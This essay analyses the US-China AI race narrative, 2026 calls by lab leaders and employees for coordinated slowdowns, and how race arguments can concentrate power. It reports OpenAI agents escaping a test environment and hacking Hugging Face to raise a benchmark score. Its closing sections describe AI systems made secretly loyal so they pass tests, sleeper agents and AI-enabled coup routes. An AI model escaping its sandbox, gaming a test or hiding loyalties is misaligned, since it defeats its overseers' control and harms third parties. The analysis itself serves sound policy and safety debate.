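Chinese labs' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). By November, Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

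Altman said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

Researchers in China disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will get there. Like Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, he thinks a true AGI would have to interact with the physical world. Someone who measured Chinese ambition only by the size of language models would miss this work.

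This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one usually made in Washington. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and they are close enough behind to matter, but there is little evidence that the Chinese state has made building it before the United States a national goal. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage that describes the existing race as mostly between American companies.

### The *Qiushi* essay

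The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has published a warning about the dangers of AI, although American opponents of regulation often assume that China will not worry about safety. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI internationally, appeared on 16 November 2026. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that no country could handle the dangers alone. During an intelligence explosion, according to the essay, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

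Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version for the journal's website, repeated the warning eleven days later, so it was evidently not a slip. But some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the author did not call for slowing down. The original essay also blamed "individual countries" for making it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. A government that wanted the chip controls lifted would have reason to make this argument.

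Other evidence suggests that the concern is real. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some loss-of-control risks before the essay appeared. China's national AI safety standards explicitly cover loss of control, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a 2024 Party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security. ifeng reported that the government's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

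China still has no such law, and few of its labs had published safety evaluations by 2025. Worrying about extinction also doesn't show that a country is not racing, since the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have worried about it for years while building frontier models. The essay is better evidence against the idea that nobody in China would listen to a safety proposal.

### Can talk of a race start one?

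In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both an AI race and describing AI development as one. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of talking about AI that would encourage cooperation. They still saw some basis for the talk of a race, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. An article summarised by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the belief in a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

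Amodei once shared this worry. According to Triolo, Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He calls the story dangerous partly because China might come to believe it and start racing.

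Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how this could happen. When racing alone is worth 9 and mutual restraint is worth 10, each government should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If both put that chance at 60%, neither races. If American speeches about global dominance then lower China's estimate to 40%, China races, although both governments would have preferred that neither did. American officials then see the new Chinese project as confirmation of their original view.

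Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai say that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it matches Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that American talk weakens the Chinese officials who favour caution.

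The critics' two main claims are in some tension. If China's government is not racing to AGI, then nine years of American race talk have not yet made it race. The talk may have had less effect than the critics feared, or it may matter much more once AGI looks close. Trump has also talked of a race, but he still met Xi Jinping in November 2026 and announced the next day that they would do "some joint guardrails" for AI.

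### The strongest reply

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing commonly answer that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, the chance of Chinese restraint in the trust dilemma is already close to zero, and American speeches cannot lower it much. This answer is hard to test because nobody has seen what China would do without American pressure.

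Chhabra has a better reply, which does not depend on whether Chinese leaders believe in AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he argues that China's technology companies can no longer refuse to help its army and intelligence services. They already sell cloud computing and cybersecurity to both, and he expects them to sell AI too. China is planning for a possible war with the United States, so he wants the American lead to be as large as possible. Even if the Chinese government now cares only about using AI in factories, it could later use a powerful model for cyberattacks.

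Chhabra also doubts that selling chips would keep China dependent. He thinks China buys a foreign technology until it can make its own, then pushes out the foreign supplier and competes with it abroad. He grants that American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term made it risky for China to keep relying on American technology. This partly supports the critics, because American pressure gave China a reason to speed up its own chipmaking. Chhabra thinks China would have done this anyway, and that the important question is how far ahead the United States can stay in the meantime.

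This is a serious argument for export controls, and Anthropic's paper *2028* makes a similar one. The argument gives much less support to the campaign against SB 1047. If the worry is that China's army will get powerful AI, a safety test in California is a problem only if it delays American companies enough to lose their lead. Tests that made models harder to steal could even help keep them from China's army.

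### When the speaker stands to gain

Chhabra works for a company that competes with Chinese labs, and he helped design the policy he is defending. This is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them wrong. People with a stake in a question often know the most about it. Nvidia probably understands the chip market better than its critics do, and frontier labs see what their models can do before anyone else. If we dismissed every claim made by someone with a financial interest, we would also have to dismiss AI developers' warnings about AI.

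Citing China in support of every policy creates a different problem, because it tells listeners almost nothing about which policies would help the United States compete. Suppose half of all proposed policies would help. A careful company mentions China for 80% of the policies that would help and 10% of those that would not. When it mentions China, the chance that the policy would help rises from 50% to 89%. A less careful company mentions China for 95% of the helpful policies and 90% of the others, so the chance rises only to 51%. These percentages are hypothetical, but a company that cites China for every item on its list is much closer to the second kind.

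The listener then has to look past the mention of China to the rest of the argument. Even if China is racing, each policy needs something else to be true:

| Policy | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips to China | China could not replace them before the American lead had done its work |
| Sell more chips to China | Keeping China dependent would be worth more than the computing power it gained |
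| Block laws that require safety tests | The tests would take long enough to threaten the American lead |
| Allow training on copyrighted work | Paying for the work, or leaving it out, would make American models noticeably weaker |
| Give AI companies more military contracts | The armed forces could put the systems to good use, and would not get them as cheaply otherwise |

The claims in the top two rows contradict each other, so people who are equally eager to beat China can still disagree about chips. Each of the other claims could be true or false regardless of what Xi Jinping intends. An engineer at an AI company is often well placed to check the third, because someone at the company knows how long the safety tests take.

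## The 2026 calls to slow down together

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies, including some who had argued for getting ahead, began asking for a way to slow all the companies down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

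On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Loss of control over an AI had now happened on a small scale at a leading lab, and Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

### The employees' statement

A week later, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. The employees asked the US government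 to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The AI workers wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The statement doesn't describe the tools a pause would need, but the most important would presumably be ways to check whether a rival had slowed down.

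More than 1,000 people, but no chief executives, had signed the statement when DW11 (2026) posted about it on LessWrong in *DW11's Shortform*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories, by then including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement's website later listed 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July. The scientific heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Jakub Pachocki, Jared Kaplan and Shengjia Zhao) signed. So did Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

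### Three objections

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This is a strong objection to American labs slowing down alone, but the employees had asked for an international effort. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman think, China might wait if it could see that American companies were waiting too. The objection would also be strong against an international effort if China refused to take part, or if nobody could build a reliable way to check that both sides were waiting.

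Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Amodei, at least, did have the power to stop. Anthropic had already answered that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this answer second-hand.

That is a reason not to stop completely, but a weaker reason to wait for the government. A company could offer to stop for three months if two named rivals did the same and let inspectors check. The company would give up little unless the rivals accepted, and if they refused, they would have to explain why. When he signed, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

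Critics also suspected the big companies of trying to keep out competitors. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". Whether a slowdown would protect incumbents depends on the rules. Compulsory audits may favour them, because small companies are less able to afford staff to deal with auditors. A limit on only the most capable models would instead hold back the leader while others caught up. But if all the frontier labs slowed down by the same amount, the leader would stay in front.

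### Pachocki, Coxon and Bessent

On 6 September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He recalled a night at the office in 2023 when he and a colleague tried to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

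OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help, according to Fortune (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two other passages from Pachocki in *An Alien Mind*. In one, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is more than the employees' statement asked of any company, though he did not say what would make withholding necessary. In the other, he wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gave this lower priority because it considered recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer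 the opposite choice. A lab that can make this choice has some control over how soon self-improvement arrives, so competition alone does not set the pace.

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

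Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), he thought many people at OpenAI had not really understood the danger, while Anthropic understood it better but could not leave the race. He called on the leading American labs to agree on a pace and, if necessary, stop improving their models for a time.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He stayed at the company anyway. Anyone who accepts his description and defends staying has to argue that Anthropic improves the odds of a good outcome even though it doesn't yet know how to build superintelligence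 safely.

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters". His remarks combine the inevitability premise with an extreme form of the decisive-lead premise, and Axios quotes no evidence for either. They also apply only to a pause by the United States alone. If nothing but the lead matters, no safety measure that takes time can be worth having, however high the risk Hubinger described.

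### When being safer is not enough

In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley argues that it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone. He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does.

But Anthropic is not certain to come first. If it has a one-in-three chance, staying in gives the world

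(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 67%.

If Anthropic left, the chance of success would be 60%, so its presence adds about 7 percentage points, far fewer than the 20 that separate it from its rivals. This assumes that the rivals would behave the same way without Anthropic. If its departure made them hurry less, and their chance of success rose from 60% to 70%, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. Coxon and Hubinger could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about how much each lab hurries the others.

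### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published four days after Coxon resigned, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

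He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. Current models were a "gold mine" for such research, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
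2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought a coordinated slowdown could give companies time for safety work while they kept their commercial advantage and the United States kept its lead. This makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also suits whichever company is in front. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published the plan.

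Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside the company could see what it had left out. They also matter for the later steps, because a rival has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether Anthropic has.

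Altman agreed within hours. In his reply, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He also told employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The head of Google DeepMind also agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

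President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage, and on 14 September called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position. However, a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator can report a broken promise but cannot punish it, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI's promise to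 admit evaluators would be more convincing if it also supported a law requiring them.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei partly answered Karpf's objection. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. He also wanted a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

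He still refused to stop or pause development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believed people could build AI safely, and wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing this, "we would stop". This promise is weaker than it sounds, because someone can believe a problem has a solution without knowing what it is. So Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence would not commit the company to stopping.

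Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research how to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

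Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay can cost a company part of its lead without postponing dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
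| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the training delay is so low largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and all these forecasts are very uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, so each new model adds another wait. Anthropic has promised this only as an experiment.

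The six weeks had purposes besides postponing dangerous AI. If Anthropic uses them to make its model much harder to steal, the pause could be worth more than the figure of 2 or 3 days suggests. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how the company is using the time. A LessWrong reader called Archimedes asked whether it had finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause was a cover for racing ahead. That relies on employees who know how the company is using its computers, though embedded evaluators could also check.

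### What China would have to agree to

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about the third step. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", and he said little in his second essay about an international agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States could not slow down for that long unless China did too.

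Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan would test Bessent's claim that China won't pause, but three months of failed negotiations would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

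Since September the two governments have taken only small steps, such as the planned hotline for AI incidents and Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei wants to seek cooperation while keeping export controls, which China resents.

### How far ahead of people may AI get?

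On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

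Such limits need a yardstick, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the word that actually comes first, p₂ to the second, and so on for N words, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, if a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would require a lab to show that its safeguards were good enough before going below a set number.

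Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

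Anthropic has an interest in which measure the industry chooses, but these objections are sound regardless. Any replacement measure would probably have to combine several tests, which would give labs more to argue about. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July statement that the world lacked the tools to pace AI, and their disagreement supports that claim.

### Who paid and who waited

| Action | Cost to the actor | Did it depend on others? |
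|---|---|---|
| Employees sign the July statement | Little, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Yes, governments would have to act |
| Coxon resigns | His job and his career in AI | No |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Outsiders may expose its failures | No |
| OpenAI promises to admit them | The same, once they have access | It followed Anthropic |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Up to six weeks of a short lead | No |
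| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait | Slower research after each new model | No, but it can end the experiment |
| Altman and Brockman propose limits | Nothing until labs agree | Yes |

OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it paused training after the Hugging Face incident, though it was responding to its own failure. Anthropic's steps show that a leading lab can slow some of its work without waiting for others, so "we cannot slow down alone" is too sweeping. However, the steps were small enough for Anthropic to remain near the front. Karpf objects that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch, which went ahead on 19 November. Delaying the launch would not have slowed research by itself, but shareholders who bought into a fast-growing company may be less patient with the next slowdown.

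### Employees acting together

The employees of 2026 had a much easier time than Leo Szilard, whose petition had to pass through the general in charge of the bomb. Their employers supported them, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. This support made signing safe, which probably helps explain how many signed. It also makes the statement poor evidence of how many employees would oppose their own management. The signers asked the government for help and did not commit to refusing any work.

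The statement still changed what people at each company knew about the others. Schulman wrote that he had signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An executive who tells staff that rivals would never agree to slow down now has to explain why those rivals' chief scientists asked for a way to do it. Six weeks later, Amodei used the statement's name for his own proposal. But he had signed the statement himself, so it is hard to say that his staff persuaded him.

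Employees have had more effect when they were ready to leave. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023, and its leaders dropped the "countries plan" after several people talked about quitting. Coxon gave up much more than the signatories did, but a lab can continue training a model after one person resigns.

No single employee or company can safely promise to stop work on automating AI research, but researchers across the leading labs could do so together. Those at each lab would pledge to stop only once an agreed share of their counterparts at the other labs had pledged the same, so nobody would have to stop first and no lab would gain on the others. The pledge would not bind anyone in China unless Chinese researchers joined, and companies might fire those who signed. It would also have less effect as AI agents took over more of the work.

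## How these arguments come to justify concentrated power

People in the seven cases asked for a bomb, a company, a lead over rivals or a contract, and gave a reason to hurry. Hardly any of them asked for unchecked power. The table compares whom they feared, which premise mattered most to their argument, what power they sought, who could have stopped them, and any date or condition they stated for giving the power up.

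| Case | Rival named | Premise that carries most weight | Power sought | Who could check it | Stated end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Nazi Germany | Inevitability: Germany would build one | A weapon to deter Hitler, later one to use on Japan | The president and a few officials. Scientists could only leave or petition | None |
| OpenAI's founding | Google DeepMind | Worse rival: Hassabis would rule the world | Control of the first AGI | Co-founders who could leave, then a nonprofit board | Musk said his control would "change quickly", with no date |
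| Pivotal act | Any careless lab | Own trustworthiness: the first AGI is safe | The ability to shut down every other AI project | Almost nobody, once it began | When humanity had decided what it wanted, with no date |
| Anthropic | Less careful labs, and China | Own trustworthiness for the company, decisive lead for the country | A place at the frontier, and a national lead of 12 to 24 months | Governments, staff and some outside reviewers | The coalition of democracies would ideally grow to include everyone, with no date |
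| National project | China | Decisive lead | One government project with military dominance | Courts, Congress, and generals who refuse illegal orders | A deal with China once victory was certain. None at home |
| "Beating China" in Washington | China | Inevitability: China will race anyway | Contracts, looser rules, and a say in who gets chips | Congress, the states, courts and voters | None |
| 2026 calls to slow down | Other labs, and China | Inevitability: others continue if one stops | Tools to slow every frontier company | Governments and outside evaluators | Dates for Anthropic's own delays. None for the wider powers |

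The 2026 calls fit the pattern least well, because the people making them wanted limits on their own companies too. But enforcing a limit requires someone with the authority to stop a company's training run, and whoever has that authority could abuse it. In the other six cases, the closest anyone came to setting a date for sharing power was when Brockman and Sutskever asked Musk to do so after two or three years, which he found "very annoying".

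### How a race widens what leaders may do

If a rival is only a few months behind, spending a year on public debate looks like a way to lose the race. At Los Alamos, some of Rotblat's colleagues put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. But urgency can also be a reason for more public control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, and he wanted them to move faster. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement also thought time was short and asked for a way to gain more.

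Secrecy then reduces the number of people who can tell whether the hurry is justified. There are good reasons for it, since a rival might steal or attack the work. But most of the staff at Los Alamos apparently heard only much later that Germany had no bomb, and Anthropic is now required to show its completely unredacted risk reports to only 200 employees. The lobbying in Washington fits this step less well because much of it was public, although Altman never produced his evidence of a Chinese AGI project.

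People who accept the need to hurry, and cannot examine the reasons for it, start to see every rule as lost time. Opponents of California's SB 1047 described a safety test as a gift to China. Rendall and colleagues quote more recent examples from Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If that were literally true, hardly any rule would be worth the delay. By contrast, Altman's first proposal to Musk for OpenAI promised to support all regulation.

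Control also tends to move to a few people, because compute is expensive and small groups keep secrets better. Musk wanted to appoint most of OpenAI's board. General Groves ran the American atomic bomb project and also judged the evidence about Germany's atomic bomb program. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred researchers to work under constant monitoring at a secure site. By contrast, looser rules in Washington helped a whole industry, and the dispute over Musk's control eventually led to another AI company.

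By this point, giving up the lead can look more dangerous than seeking it did, because the rival has been racing too and is now more frightened. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, and anyone who destroyed the world's GPUs would have to monitor chip factories for decades. But in 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected, and in November 2026 Anthropic gave up some of its lead without waiting for its competitors.

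Each of these steps can be reasonable by itself, but together they are dangerous because each one removes people who might have objected to the next. For example, if only a few people see the evidence about a rival, few can point out that the emergency is over. This can happen without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could "organically" become a de facto world government. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Anyone who believes both claims has little reason to let outsiders interfere.

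Leaders of AI companies can recognise the danger of concentrated power and still add to it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei is uneasy about how power in the AI industry became concentrated "overnight" and by accident. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they could "brainwash" their millions of users. He also worried that autonomous weapons might leave too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Amodei deserves credit for including his own industry, but a chief executive's warning protects people only if someone outside the company can act on it.

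### From an AI lead to political control

Power is unequal today, but many people still share it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, while the largest economy earns at most a quarter of the world's GDP and the largest company less than 1%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

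Whether a small lead could grow that large depends on r, the returns to research effort. As AI takes over research, the number of researchers grows, but new discoveries get harder to make. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added researchers and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else interfered, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A competitor three months behind would then be missing up to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The estimates are very uncertain, though, and a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent the acceleration.

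Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes a scenario in which a government's police and army need AI to defend against AI, and only the leading company's systems are good enough. They would then have to rely on the same AI they were defending against, such as Claude. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the systems working for the government would in effect be double agents.

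In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could turn such a lead into political control. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced soldiers and officials, that person might need no human supporters to stage a coup.

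The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive replaces most of the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys drones that one of these systems designed. The drones pass every test because they act on their secret loyalty only when ordered to. The group might also have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, strategy or weapons design, which would make it easier to hide such loyalties and plan the coup.

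| Route to a coup | How it would work | Safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader even when the orders are illegal | Divide control among many officers, or require several approvals and let courts veto orders |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI secretly obeys someone outside the chain of command | Let outside auditors inspect models, training data and code. Buy from several independent suppliers |
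| Hacking | A group with far better hacking tools disables some military robots and takes over the rest | Give the tools first to the people defending critical systems, and have several parties monitor them |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories make weapons without workers who might report it | Make several government bodies oversee weapons research and any factory that could switch to weapons |
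| Conventional power grab | A leader uses AI for propaganda, legal loopholes and selective prosecution | Share strategic AI with all parties and branches of government, and ban partisan use |

The race argument could help someone concentrate power in several of these ways. An executive or president could demand exclusive access to advanced AI on security grounds, and fear of war could lead an army to deploy robots before deciding whom they should obey.

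All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Researchers had by then built simple "sleeper agents" that hid their goals, but Davidson and colleagues say that this deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods may also improve. A company would also have to get past its own government, which is the main reason *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance of a company's leader taking control at only about 8%. It estimates a 23% chance overall that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Both figures are largely gut estimates. Most of the 23% involves a head of government, and the most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Keeping democracies ahead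 should make the first route harder, but bringing a president and a leading lab closer together to do it could make the second easier.

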